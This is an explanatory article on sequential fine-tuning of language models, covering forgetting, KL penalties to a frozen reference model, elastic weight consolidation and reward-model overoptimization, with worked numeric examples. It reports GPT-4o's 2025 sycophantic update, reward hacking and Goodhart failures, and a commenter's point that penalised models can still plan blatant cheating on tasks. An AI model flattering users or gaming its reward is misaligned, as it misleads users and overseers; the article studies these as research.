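# Stability and plasticity in sequentially fine-tuned language models: the costs of holding a model close to a fixed reference

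## Why a model trained in rounds must both keep and change its behaviour

Sequential fine-tuning means training one language model in successive rounds, on different data or towards different goals, with each round starting from the result of the last. A language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). All its abilities depend on the same large set of adjustable numbers, called weights, and each round of training adjusts them towards a new target. The procedure itself does nothing to protect what earlier rounds achieved, so a round that improves a chatbot's legal answers may also make it worse at arithmetic or more willing to help someone commit burglary.

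Developers commonly guard against this by keeping a frozen copy of the model, called the reference model, and penalising the trained model for drifting away from it. The copy is usually taken before the round. It has the model's bad behaviours as well as its good ones, and the penalty discourages changes to both.

### From raw text to a chat product

The K2 Team's *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes the full training sequence for a family of six open models from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence. Each stage starts from the checkpoint, or saved set of weights, that the previous stage produced. The largest model was first pretrained to predict the next token across 15.1 trillion tokens of web text, code, mathematics and scientific writing, then trained on another 1.9 trillion tokens of more carefully chosen material. Pretraining supplies most of a model's knowledge, but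 a pretrained model is mainly good at continuing text, and turning it into an assistant takes further rounds of training, called post-training.

In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the developer gives the model example answers to imitate. In preference training and reinforcement learning (RL), people or programs score or compare answers, and training makes the higher-rated ones more likely. According to *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026), developers commonly first use SFT to establish broad useful behaviour, then preference optimisation to reshape style, safety and quality. Some developers use a different order. The K2 Team first used RL to train separate experts in five domains, then merged their weights into one model and finished with SFT. According to *What Broke & Why* (2026), the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 went through SFT, RL, SFT again and RL again.

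Training continues after release. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the company shipped five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in the year after the model's launch in ChatGPT in May 2024, each with new post-training. Customers then train models further. *LLM Evolution as an Industry-Scale Ecosystem* (Jiang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes chains in which a general model becomes a model for finance or law, which then becomes a model for a single product.

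OpenAI describes its post-training as starting from a pretrained base, so an update could repeat the whole post-training process instead of training the last chat model further. Jiang and colleagues separate these cases, and only the second, which continues from the old weights, counts as sequential fine-tuning. Customers can seldom choose between them, because they usually start from a model already trained for chat and safety and lack the data used to train it. Riemer, Miehling and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Effectiveness of Approximate Regularized Replay for Efficient Supervised Fine-Tuning* that publishers of open-weight models almost never release that data.

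### Less flattery, and a different set of refusals

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished rolling out an update that led GPT-4o to flatter users, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. It had combined several changes, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that together these changes weakened the main reward signal, which had limited flattery.

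OpenAI could go back to an earlier version because that version was better. But if a chat model has flattered people since its first release, flattering less is a new conversational target, and any earlier version used as a reference will also flatter people.

A new safety target can require a model to start refusing some requests and stop refusing others. Suppose a lab's chat model fulfils requests to clone a private person's voice, but refuses to explain how to kill a frozen computer process because an earlier round of safety training left it treating this as violence. The lab wants to reverse these two behaviours and leave every other refusal and helpful answer unchanged. The natural training set pairs harmful prompts with refusals and harmless lookalikes with helpful answers. In *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026) built a set of this kind,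 with 350 harmful prompts and 150 harmless ones. They used it to preserve existing safety behaviour through later rounds, but the same format would also work for installing a new rule.

### The stability-plasticity dilemma

Stability is how well a model keeps its earlier abilities and behaviour while it trains on something new. Plasticity is how well it learns the new target. Forgetting is the fall in performance on earlier tasks or behaviours after a later round of training.

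Stephen Grossberg, who builds mathematical models of the brain, named the stability-plasticity dilemma in 1980. In *Adaptive resonance theory*, Grossberg (2013) gives the example of a person who learns a new friend's face without forgetting the faces of their family. A theory of the brain has to explain both the learning and the remembering. In his own theory, fast learning happens when an incoming pattern matches a learned expectation well enough, and a pattern that looks new gets its own category, which leaves the old ones unchanged. Grossberg also holds that forgetting is sometimes right. The settings that controlled an infant's arm would cause problems in an adult, so the brain does well to overwrite them. A chatbot's tendency to flatter is arguably also something that later training should overwrite.

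In early tests, ordinary neural networks quickly lost what they had learned when they were trained on something new. In 1989 Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen trained a small network on the 17 single-digit sums that involve a one until it got them all right, then trained it on the 17 sums that involve a two. *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* (French, 1999) reports that accuracy on the old sums fell from 100% to 20% within one to five trials on the new ones. Five trials later it was 1%, and by 15 trials the network got none of the old sums right. By contrast, people who learn one list of word pairs and then a conflicting list lose the old pairs gradually.

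French attributes the forgetting of earlier training to a network's single set of shared weights, which also lets it generalise. When McCloskey and Cohen trained a network on two conflicting lists mixed together, it learned both, so the forgetting came from training on one list after the other and not from a lack of capacity.

Much larger networks still lose earlier abilities when trained on a new task. Riemer and colleagues fine-tuned four sizes of Qwen 2.5 Instruct, a model already trained for chat, on just 1,000 examples of a single task, such as simplifying a text or writing headlines. Average scores on six general benchmarks fell by 9.3 points for the smallest model (1.5 billion weights) and by 20.9 for the largest (14 billion). After fine-tuning, the largest model scored lower than the smallest had before it.

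### Putting numbers on keeping and changing

Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026), in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, use a plain pair of definitions:

Learning = accuracy on the new task after the round − accuracy on it before

Retention = average accuracy on old tasks after the round − average accuracy on them before

Retention is usually negative, and forgetting is retention with the sign flipped. The old tasks span nine categories, including writing code and refusing harmful prompts.

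One such pair of numbers is weak evidence about a method, because the same method gives different pairs at different settings. In a tool-use experiment, Joshi and colleagues compared two SFT runs that differed in learning rate (how far each step moves the weights) and batch size (how many examples go into a step). The gentler run scored 1.03 points lower on the new task but kept 9.27 points more of the old abilities. Anyone who picked the run with the higher tool-use score would have concluded that SFT causes catastrophic forgetting.

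The remedy is to compare curves drawn from many runs of each method. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, trained dozens of models with each method, plotted old-task performance against new-task performance, and drew the Pareto frontier, which consists of the runs where no further gain on the new task was possible without more forgetting. At a given level of new-task performance, the better method is the one whose frontier shows higher old-task performance. The frontier does not determine which point on it to choose. Joshi and colleagues mostly choose by adding learning and retention together, which gives a point of tool use the same weight as a point of everything else, though a hospital might weight them differently.

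Evaluating safety requires two more measures. The harmful-compliance rate is the share of harmful requests that a model fulfils. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado compute it on 240 prompts from the HarmBench test set, using a second model to judge whether each reply is harmful. The over-refusal rate is the share of harmless requests, worded to resemble harmful ones, that a model refuses. They compute it on 500 prompts from OR-Bench and 250 from XSTest. Either rate is nearly useless alone, since a model that refuses everything has a harmful-compliance rate of zero.

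Whether either rate measures stability or plasticity depends on what the round was meant to change. If the developer set out to tighten refusals, a fall in the compliance rate shows new learning, but if the round was about German summaries, a rise shows forgetting. A behaviour that nobody tests can also disappear without changing any measured rate. OpenAI's automated evaluations of the April update "generally looked good" because none of the tests used to decide on deployment measured flattery.

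### How far one model has moved from another

Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution lies from another:

KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(y) · log( P(y) / Q(y) )

The KL divergence of P from Q is the average, over outcomes drawn from P, of the log of the ratio of each outcome's probability under P to its probability under Q. It is zero when the distributions are identical. People often call it a distance, but Lambert notes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that it isn't strictly one. Among other reasons, it is not symmetric.

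Take a prompt with only two possible replies, a flattering one and a plain one. The reference model flatters 90% of the time, and the newly trained model 50% of the time. With natural logarithms:

KL(new ‖ reference) = 0.5 · ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 · ln(0.5/0.1) ≈ 0.51

KL(reference ‖ new) = 0.9 · ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 · ln(0.1/0.5) ≈ 0.37

Reverse KL, or KL(new ‖ reference), averages over the new model's replies, so it is large when the new model often gives replies that were very unlikely under the reference. Forward KL, or KL(reference ‖ new), averages over the reference's replies, so it is large when the new model has become very unlikely to give replies that the reference gave often. Penalties in reinforcement learning normally use reverse KL, but Shenfeld and colleagues measure drift with forward KL, so the two sets of figures are not directly comparable.

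Reverse KL penalises a behaviour more heavily the rarer it was in the reference model. If the reference gave a plain reply one time in ten, a model that always gives it has a divergence of ln 10, about 2.3. If the reference refused a certain request one time in a thousand, a model that always refuses it has a divergence of ln 1000, about 6.9.

### Reward minus penalty

The standard objective, as Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, write it, is to maximise

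E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL( π(y | x) ‖ π_ref(y | x) )

Here x is a prompt from the training set and y is a reply sampled from the model being trained. That model gives the reply probability π(y | x), and the frozen reference gives it probability π_ref(y | x). The reward r(x, y) is a score for the reply, often from a separate reward model fitted to human comparisons. E is the average over prompts and sampled replies. The penalty strength β is the amount of reward subtracted per unit of KL divergence.

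In the usual setup, the starting model and the reference are the same SFT checkpoint, so the penalty begins at zero. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty: a reward model is accurate only on replies similar to those it was trained on, and without a penalty the trained model can collapse onto a few high-scoring answers. Reducing forgetting is not one of their reasons, but Shenfeld and colleagues write that practitioners noticed this effect while using the penalty. According to Lambert, most implementations of reinforcement learning from human feedback still include the penalty as of 2026.

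To see what β does, give the plain reply from the example a reward of 1 and the flattering reply 0.

| Share of plain replies | KL to the reference | Objective at β = 0.1 | Objective at β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (no change) | 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 50% | 0.51 | 0.45 | −0.01 |
| 90% | 1.76 | 0.72 | −0.86 |

The optimal policy has a closed form. At β = 0.1, it drops flattery almost entirely. At β = 1, it gives plain replies only about 23% of the time. Both columns use the same reference.

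Riemer and colleagues attached the same kind of penalty to SFT, with the chat-trained starting model as a fixed reference. Averaged over their four model sizes and five tasks:

| β | Points lost on general benchmarks | Points gained on the new task |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15.4 | 2.5 |
| 0.001 | 8.4 | 2.7 |
| 0.01 | 1.2 | 1.8 |
| 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.7 |

The columns use different scales (the gains are in BERTScore, a measure of similarity to a model answer), so their points are not equivalent. A very weak penalty did no harm, but by β = 0.1 the model had stopped forgetting and nearly stopped learning. None of the five tasks required a model to reverse an ingrained habit, which is harder.

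### The training methods

SFT raises the probability of a demonstration one token at a time, by minimising −Σ log π(next demonstration token | prompt and the demonstration so far). Lambert shows that minimising this loss amounts to minimising forward KL from the demonstrations to the model. The demonstrations come from people or other models, so they may be very different from anything the model being trained would have produced.

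Policy-gradient reinforcement learning is on-policy because it trains the model on replies the model itself writes. Each reply gets an advantage A, its reward relative to other replies to the same prompt. Training minimises −E[ A(x, y) · log π(y | x) ], which makes better-than-average replies more likely and worse ones less likely. It does not directly change the probability of replies the model never samples.

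Direct preference optimisation (DPO) works from pairs in which people preferred reply y_w to reply y_l, and it needs neither a separate reward model nor sampling during training. It minimises

−log σ( β · log[ π(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x) ] − β · log[ π(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x) ] )

where σ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Training widens the gap between the preferred and the rejected reply, measured relative to the reference, so the reference and β are both still there inside the loss.

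Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) is a way to store the change, and it can be used with any of these objectives. It freezes the existing weights and trains small matrices whose product is added to them. For GPT-3, *LoRA* (2021) reports up to 10,000 times fewer trainable parameters than full fine-tuning. Training few parameters does not guarantee a small change in behaviour. The losses that Riemer and colleagues measured all came from LoRA adapters less than 0.5% the size of the model.

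### Four views on the reference

Researchers disagree about how to preserve old behaviour while training in new behaviour. Some keep the reference fixed and focus on choosing the penalty strength β. Others let the reference move as the model improves, or apply the penalty only to some prompts or tokens, because they consider the old model a poor guide to the new behaviour. A third group drops the penalty and trains on the model's own outputs, expecting these on-policy updates to stay close to the starting model without it. A fourth group protects old behaviour by mixing old examples into the new round, limiting changes to the weights that matter most to earlier tasks, or averaging the new model with the old one.

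## The case for holding a model close to a fixed reference

Most of what a chat model does has nothing to do with its next round of training. A round meant to reduce flattery rewards plain replies but provides no information about arithmetic, German grammar or how to respond to requests for help with a burglary. The starting model already has ways of handling all of these, learned from far more training than the new round will supply. People who favour a fixed reference conclude that the model should behave as it did before unless the reward gives a reason to change, and that a bigger change needs a better reason. Training the model to maximise reward minus β times its KL divergence from the reference makes this rule exact.

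### The optimum of the penalised objective

For a single prompt, the objective is

Σ π(y) · r(y) − β Σ π(y) · log( π(y) / π_ref(y) )

where both sums run over all possible replies. Moving the reward inside the logarithm combines them:

−β Σ π(y) · log( π(y) / [ π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) ] )

The expression in square brackets is almost a probability distribution, except that its values don't add up to one. Dividing by their total, Z(x) = Σ π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β), fixes that and gives

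π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

The objective is now β · log Z(x) − β · KL(π ‖ π*). Training cannot affect the first term, and the KL divergence is zero only when π equals π*, so π* is the only optimal policy. Lambert calls π* the reward-tilted reference in *Lecture 10* of a course on post-training.

The formula is easier to read as a rule about odds. For any two replies, the new odds are the reference's odds multiplied by exp((r₁ − r₂)/β). In the flattery example, the reference gives plain replies at odds of 1 to 9, and plain replies earn 1 more in reward than flattering ones. At β = 1 the multiplier is e, about 2.7, which gives the 23% share of plain replies mentioned earlier. At β = 0.1 it is about 22,000, and flattery nearly disappears.

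If two replies have equal rewards, the multiplier is 1 and their relative odds stay the same as under the reference. If all replies to a prompt have equal rewards, the best policy for that prompt is the reference itself. The optimum therefore changes the relative odds only of replies whose rewards differ, which is most of what a developer worried about forgetting could ask for. But a reply that the reference never gives also stays at zero probability, whatever its reward.

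### The reference as prior, the reward as evidence

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, point out that without a KL penalty, the best policy puts all its probability on the highest-scoring text, or spreads it over several if they tie. A better reward model would not help, because even a reward that captured human preferences perfectly could lead to a language model that produces only one text, which nobody would want. They call this distribution collapse, and cite work on translation, summarisation, dialogue and code in which models trained on reward alone became less fluent and more repetitive.

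They then point out that π* has the form of Bayes' rule, which multiplies a prior belief by the strength of the evidence and rescales the result to give an updated belief. Here π_ref is the prior and exp(r/β) is the evidence. Suppose the reward for a text is the log of the probability that it is inoffensive. Then exp(r) is that probability, and at β = 1 the optimum is the distribution of texts the reference would write, given that they are inoffensive. The model keeps its range of subjects, styles and opinions except where it is correlated with giving offence.

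β sets how much the evidence counts. Since exp(r/β) is exp(r) raised to the power 1/β, setting β to 0.1 has the same effect as observing the same evidence ten times over. *Agentic Monte Carlo* proves the equivalence with β included, for an agent's whole sequence of states instead of a single text; *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) credits the result to Korbak and colleagues and to older work that treats control as inference.

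On this reading the penalty is part of the definition of the goal, because without a prior there is nothing to update. This reading also lets a developer ask separately whether the target distribution is wrong and whether training has failed to reach it. Korbak and colleagues admit that their account gives little help in choosing settings such as β. It also leaves open whether the reference should be the prior. In their paper the reference is a raw pretrained model, while in most chat training it is a model that has already been through SFT.

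### Counterparts in supervised training

Supervised fine-tuning has no reward, but a developer can still add a penalty for leaving the old model behind. The simplest version pulls every weight back towards its starting value:

L(w) = L_new(w) + (α/2) Σ (wᵢ − wᵢ⁰)²

L_new is the loss on the new data, wᵢ⁰ is the starting value of weight i, and α sets the strength of the penalty. Li, Grandvalet and Davoine (2018), in *Explicit Inductive Bias for Transfer Learning with Convolutional Networks*, call this penalty L2-SP, with SP standing for "starting point". Ordinary weight decay instead pulls weights towards zero, and so away from the values learned in earlier training. In Bayesian terms, L2-SP is a Gaussian prior centred on the old weights, with the same width for every weight. Li and colleagues used it on image classifiers, mainly to improve results on the new task. The developer has to store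 the starting value of every weight.

An equal pull on every weight is crude, because some weights matter a great deal to old abilities and others hardly at all. Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, derived a more selective penalty, elastic weight consolidation (EWC), from Bayes' rule. For a network that learns task A and then task B,

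log p(θ | A and B) = log p(B | θ) + log p(θ | A) − log p(B)

The first term on the right is the ordinary training objective for task B. Everything the network needs from task A is in the second term, the probability of each setting of the weights θ given A's data. Nobody can compute that exactly for a large network, so Kirkpatrick and colleagues approximate it with a Gaussian centred on the weights found for task A. Its precision, or narrowness, in each direction comes from the diagonal of the Fisher information matrix. The resulting loss is

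L(θ) = L_B(θ) + Σ (λ/2) · Fᵢ · (θᵢ − θᵢ,A)²

Fᵢ is the average squared slope of the log-probability of the network's outputs with respect to weight i. It is large when a small change in that weight changes the outputs a lot. For small changes, half the Fisher-weighted squared distance approximates the KL divergence between the old and new outputs on task A's inputs (the diagonal version ignores interactions between weights). EWC therefore penalises roughly the same thing as a KL penalty measured on the old data.

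Kirkpatrick and colleagues tested EWC on handwritten digits, with each new task shuffling the pixels in a different fixed way. Plain training quickly lost the first task. Pulling all weights equally toward their old values preserved much of it but kept the network from learning the second task properly. With EWC, the network learned the second task and retained the first. On sets of ten Atari games, plain training left a total score below 1 on a scale where 10 means human level at every game, while agents with EWC learned to play several. Loke, Quadri and colleagues (2025) replicated the work under the same title and also found much less forgetting on the digit tasks, with slightly slower learning of new ones. These networks are small, and the pixel-shuffling tasks never require a network to reverse an old answer.

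Learning without Forgetting leaves the weights free and constrains the outputs. Li and Hoiem (2016), in *Learning without Forgetting*, first run the old network on the new task's images and record the probabilities it gives to the old labels. They then train on

L = L_new + λ · L_old, where L_old = −Σ y′ᵢ · log ŷ′ᵢ

Here y′ᵢ is the recorded probability of old label i and ŷ′ᵢ is the current one. Taking square roots and rescaling softens both, which gives more weight to labels that the old network rated unlikely. Minimising L_old is equivalent to minimising forward KL from the old outputs to the new, so this is distillation with the earlier model as the teacher.

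| Method | What it penalises | Inputs it uses | What the developer must store |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL penalty in RL | Reverse KL from the reference | New prompts, with replies from the new model | A frozen copy of the model, run on every sampled reply |
| L2 pull | Distance between weights | None | One old value per weight |
| EWC | Distance between weights, scaled by importance | Old inputs, once | An old value and an importance score per weight |
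| Learning without Forgetting | Difference between old and new outputs | New inputs | The old model's outputs on those inputs |

### A frozen model in place of missing data

Training on old and new data together, as McCloskey and Cohen did with their mixed lists, is still the benchmark. Li and Hoiem treat it as the upper bound on what their method can achieve. But they write that old data may be unrecorded, proprietary or too cumbersome to use again. Kirkpatrick and colleagues add that storage for replayed examples grows with the number of tasks. Someone who downloads an open-weight chat model almost never has the data it was trained on, as Riemer and colleagues noted.

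The old model's weights can stand in for some of the missing data. A frozen model gives a probability to every possible next token on any prompt, whereas a stored example shows only one answer. If the old model found two good phrasings about equally likely, its probabilities preserve both. A developer can also query it on prompts that were never in the old data. Riemer and colleagues' results at β = 0.01 show how well this can work in a language model.

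The weak point of both the KL penalty and Learning without Forgetting is that they normally compare the models on the new round's prompts. Li and Hoiem concede that new images may represent the old task poorly. In their experiments, matching outputs on the new images still preserved most of the old performance, but they report that the developers of a nearly identical method, A-LTM, saw much heavier losses and concluded that keeping the old data was necessary. Li and Hoiem attribute the difference mainly to the choice of tasks, since they added small tasks to networks trained on large datasets and the A-LTM developers did the reverse. Fine-tuning a chat model on a few thousand examples is closer to Li and Hoiem's situation.

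Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) measures how important each weight is on the old inputs, so someone has to run it before those data disappear. A model's publisher could release the importance scores alongside the weights. Otherwise, a customer has to estimate importance from substitute data, and the protection depends on how well those data represent the originals.

### Limiting the exploitation of an imperfect reward

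The older and more common argument for the penalty, the first of two that Rafailov and colleagues give, is that a reward model's scores become less trustworthy as training moves the language model away from the kind of replies that people compared.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this at OpenAI. Human labels were too expensive, so a reward model with 6 billion weights played the part of the human judges. They used its "gold" scores to label 100,000 comparisons and trained smaller reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion weights, to predict them. Then they optimised GPT-3 models, already trained by SFT, against one of the smaller models and watched both scores. The smaller model's score kept rising. The gold score rose, peaked and fell. With d as the square root of KL(trained ‖ initial), the gold score under reinforcement learning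 followed

R(d) = d · (a − b · log d)

where a and b depend on the reward model's size and training data. By this formula the peak comes at d = exp(a/b − 1), and further movement makes the model worse by the standard the developers care about. Larger reward models and more comparisons gave higher gold scores. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models were barely better than chance.

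Distance from the initial model therefore mattered much more than the explicit KL penalty. Gao and colleagues varied the penalty's strength and found that the gold score depended only on how far the model had moved. A penalised run settled earlier, but its gold score was no better than that of an unpenalised run stopped at the same distance, so the effect was "akin to early stopping". The penalised runs also had a larger gap between the proxy and gold scores, and Gao and colleagues set the penalty to zero in their other experiments. They warn that the result may be sensitive to training settings. It still supports a limit on distance, which a developer could enforce with a stopping rule instead of a penalty.

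Later experiments have reproduced the rise and fall in other settings. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the same curve fits methods such as DPO, which have no separate reward model, when quality is measured by GPT-4's preferences. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues, October 2026) reports that training on a preference reward model alone, for clinical counselling and for creative writing, continuously raised the reward model's score, while results on outside benchmarks eventually declined. Habits that the reward model rewarded spread to most replies and to the trained model's reasoning, which the reward model did not explicitly score.

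How far should a model be allowed to move? Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, give the clearest answer so far. They assume that the true quality of replies follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ and that the reference chooses among replies without regard to quality. If K is the largest KL divergence allowed, a standard inequality limits the gain in true quality to K/t + tσ²/2 for every positive t. The best choice of t gives

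gain ≤ σ · √(2K)

A KL budget of 2 therefore allows at most two standard deviations of improvement. M comparisons can identify only so many good replies, which sets a second limit of σ · √(2 log(1 + 2pM)), where p is the share of all replies that are relevant to a given prompt. Past the point where the two limits meet, moving the model further from the reference risks exploiting errors and guarantees no further gain. The budget should therefore grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, so ten times the data justifies about 2.3 more units of KL.

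Aouad and colleagues checked the second limit with a 70-billion-weight reward model as judge and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. When the labels had no noise, the square root of log M explained 97% to 99% of the variation in peak quality. Plain log M fitted almost as well in several tests, so the square root form is less certain than the finding that quality grows slowly. They also selected or reweighted replies from a fixed chat-trained model instead of training a new one. Still, their results offer guidance on how strongly to hold a model to its reference, which the Bayesian account lacks. A developer can also enforce a KL budget directly. According to Lambert, the first work to apply reinforcement learning from human feedback to language models set a target KL and raised or lowered β by up to 2% at a time to stay near it.

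For some rewards, limiting KL divergence from the reference does not help, however tight the limit. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) treat the reward as true quality plus an error. If the error is heavy-tailed, meaning that enormous errors are rare but not exponentially rare, a policy can behave like the reference almost always and very occasionally give a reply with an enormous error. Its average reward can then be arbitrarily high while its KL divergence approaches zero and its true quality stays at the reference's level. If the error is light-tailed and independent of quality, the KL penalty works, and relaxing it steadily improves the replies.

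The two open reward models that Kwa and colleagues examined looked light-tailed. For one of the models, Starling 7B, they searched for token sequences with unusually high scores. A policy that used the best such sequence 1% of the time would gain only about 0.03 reward despite a large KL divergence of 13.35. But they doubt that real reward errors are independent of quality, and conclude that KL penalties alone cannot explain why training on flawed rewards has gone as well as it has.

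There are now alternatives to the KL penalty for limiting reward hacking. Baldo and colleagues have a language model inspect replies during training and write new penalties for the bad habits it finds. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, steer training away from sharp peaks in the reward, where they expect it to be least accurate, and report better results than with a KL penalty across several tasks. Deng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, use a different kind of reference. They confine each update to directions associated with clean training, which delayed the use of shortcuts in mathematics.

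Many developers have dropped the KL penalty for tasks where a program can check the answer. Lambert reports that GLM-5 and recent Kimi models don't use one. In Lambert's own work on TMax, a terminal agent, a small penalty made training collapses less severe but lowered the reward, so the final recipe left it out. Checkable rewards are much harder to over-optimise than learned ones. The argument that imperfect rewards justify a penalty therefore applies best to conversational style and borderline refusals, where the reward is usually a learned estimate of what people prefer.

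### How much safety rests on a known starting model

The remaining argument concerns systems that fulfill requests in unintended ways. A LessWrong post, *how load bearing is kl divergence from a known good base*, discusses an old thought experiment about a device that makes any requested outcome more likely. Its owner asks it to get their mother out of a burning building, and the building explodes and throws her clear. The post suggests that failures like this were common in the game-playing systems of the 2010s but are uncommon in language models. It offers scale, training on human text, and the objectives used in modern reinforcement learning as possible explanations.

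The author reviews methods from 1992 to 2024 and favours objectives that keep a model close to a fixed reference. Over that period, researchers increasingly limited how far an update could shift the probabilities of a model's actions. If training rewards carrying someone out through the front door and punishes leaving them inside, such an update makes carrying them out more likely but barely changes the probability of using explosives to get them out. A model would then seldom try a bizarre plan unless something similar had already worked. The author says this makes surprises rarer but doesn't rule them out, and that it would be better to limit changes in outcomes than changes in actions.

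The history conflates limits on each update with limits on the total change from the initial model, however. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), one of the methods in the series, limits each update relative to a very recent version of the model. Many small updates can still add up to a large change, and in Gao and colleagues' unpenalised PPO runs the KL divergence from the initial model grew roughly with the square of the number of steps. Only a penalty against a fixed reference, or a rule for when to stop, keeps the final model close to the initial one.

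With a fixed reference, the closed-form optimum guarantees that if rewards for a prompt span a range R, no reply becomes more than exp(R/β) times as likely as it was under the reference. For R = 1 and β = 1, a disastrous reply with a probability of one in a million stays below three in a million, however highly the reward model scores it. At β = 0.1, the same reply could reach about 2%. The guarantee requires a bounded reward, which Kwa and colleagues also suggest as one way to prevent their catastrophic case.

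It also depends on reaching the optimum, and a low KL divergence alone is much weaker evidence. A model with a KL divergence of only 1 from its reference can show a behaviour in more than 9% of its replies that the reference shows in one in a million, if all the change is concentrated on that behaviour. Gao and colleagues also warn that small, well-targeted changes can alter behaviour substantially within a small KL budget.

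A commenter on the LessWrong post objects that the penalty works mostly from sentence to sentence. It stops a model from producing gibberish, but the commenter thinks it does little to constrain long-term plans, so a model can still write paragraphs of natural prose that lead to blatant cheating on the task. The objection is strongest for long tasks, because each step in a bad plan can look ordinary. A penalty on the probability of the whole sequence does count every step, but a step that is likely under the reference adds little to the penalty. If the reference would write such a plan fairly often, the penalty offers almost no protection.

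*Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) accepts the Bayesian reading and counts it in favour of KL penalties, since a model trained with one approximates the pretrained model updated on the reward. Like Gao and colleagues, it cautions that in practice an explicit penalty often changes little compared with stopping training at a chosen KL. If so, any safety inherited from the starting model depends on staying near it, whether through a penalty or early stopping.

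### Good where it matters, and already close

All three arguments depend on the reference behaving well where it matters. A raw pretrained model is known in the sense that it writes roughly as people do, but that doesn't make it a good reference. Korbak and colleagues open their paper by noting that such models produce offensive, biased and dishonest text. A model already trained for chat and safety is a better prior for refusals, but the formula also treats its mistakes as prior knowledge.

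They also assume that the wanted change is small, meaning that the reference already gives the wanted reply reasonably often. If a model flatters in nine replies out of ten, training can still reward the one plain reply. The assumption fails for the lab with the voice-cloning problem. Its chat model is a good reference for nearly every prompt, but it almost never gives the wanted reply to the two kinds of request the lab cares about.

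## How a fixed reference can block useful updates

Suppose the lab's chat model refuses one voice-cloning request in a thousand. Critics of the fixed reference describe several ways it can hold back a change that everyone wants. These ways affect different parts of training, so a developer can encounter one without the others.

### When the reference almost never gives the wanted reply

At the optimum of the penalised objective, the odds of the wanted reply are the reference's odds multiplied by exp(Δ/β), where Δ is the extra reward that the wanted reply earns. The rule also covers a whole kind of reply, such as refusals, if all replies of that kind earn the same reward. If the reference gives the wanted kind with probability p, the trained model gives it half the time when

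Δ/β = ln( (1 − p) / p )

For p = 0.001, this is ln 999, about 6.9. If the reward is 1 higher for a refusal than for an answer, β can be at most about 0.145.

| Share of wanted replies under the reference | Δ/β needed to reach half | Share at Δ/β = 5 | Share at Δ/β = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 2.2 | 94% | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 100 | 4.6 | 60% | 99.6% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 6.9 | 13% | 96% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 13.8 | 0.015% | 2% |

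These figures assume that reward takes only two values and that training reaches the optimum. Each time the desired response is ten times rarer in the reference model, the required Δ/β rises by about 2.3. A developer normally sets one β for a whole training round. At Δ/β = 5, training would nearly eliminate a habit that the model already avoids one time in ten, but the lab's model would still fulfil 87% of voice-cloning requests. Lowering β would raise the share of refusals, but it would also loosen the constraint on the model's other behaviour.

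The direction of the KL divergence matters a great deal here. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, derive the optimum for a forward KL penalty:

π*(y) = β · π_ref(y) / (Λ − r(y))

where Λ is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. With a reward of 1 for refusing, 0 for answering and β = 0.2, this formula takes refusals from one in a thousand to about 80%, compared with 13% under reverse KL. The forward KL penalty depends mainly on how far the old replies have fallen, whereas reverse KL also charges for how rare the new reply used to be. Developers usually intend to use reverse KL, though GX-Chen and colleagues note that GRPO, a popular reinforcement learning method, may have estimated forward KL by accident.

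Reaching the optimum is a separate problem, because on-policy training learns only from replies that the model produces. If the lab samples eight replies per prompt, fewer than 1% of its voice-cloning prompts will yield a refusal to reward. In *Why Alignment Must Precede Distillation*, Cha and Cho (2025) call this scarcity a sampling trap and the penalty's resistance to rare replies a learning trap. A strong penalty prolongs the sampling trap by keeping the model near the reference, but it doesn't create it. At the first step, the model is usually identical to the reference, so removing the penalty would not make a refusal more likely.

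Cha and Cho tested what happens when the reference covers too little. Developers who want a small model often distil a large one first, then train the small one on preferences, using a fixed copy of it as the reference. Distillation tends to keep common behaviour and lose rare behaviour. In a toy experiment, the full range of behaviour was eight clusters of points on a plane, and the reward peaked at one of them. A broad model covered six clusters, and distilling it left four or three. Cha and Cho tried both orders: training the broad model on the reward and then distilling it, and distilling it before training. Over 20 random seeds, training first earned more reward, with less variation between runs. The models distilled first did not catch up when given extra training steps, and the results followed the same pattern with PPO, GRPO and DPO.

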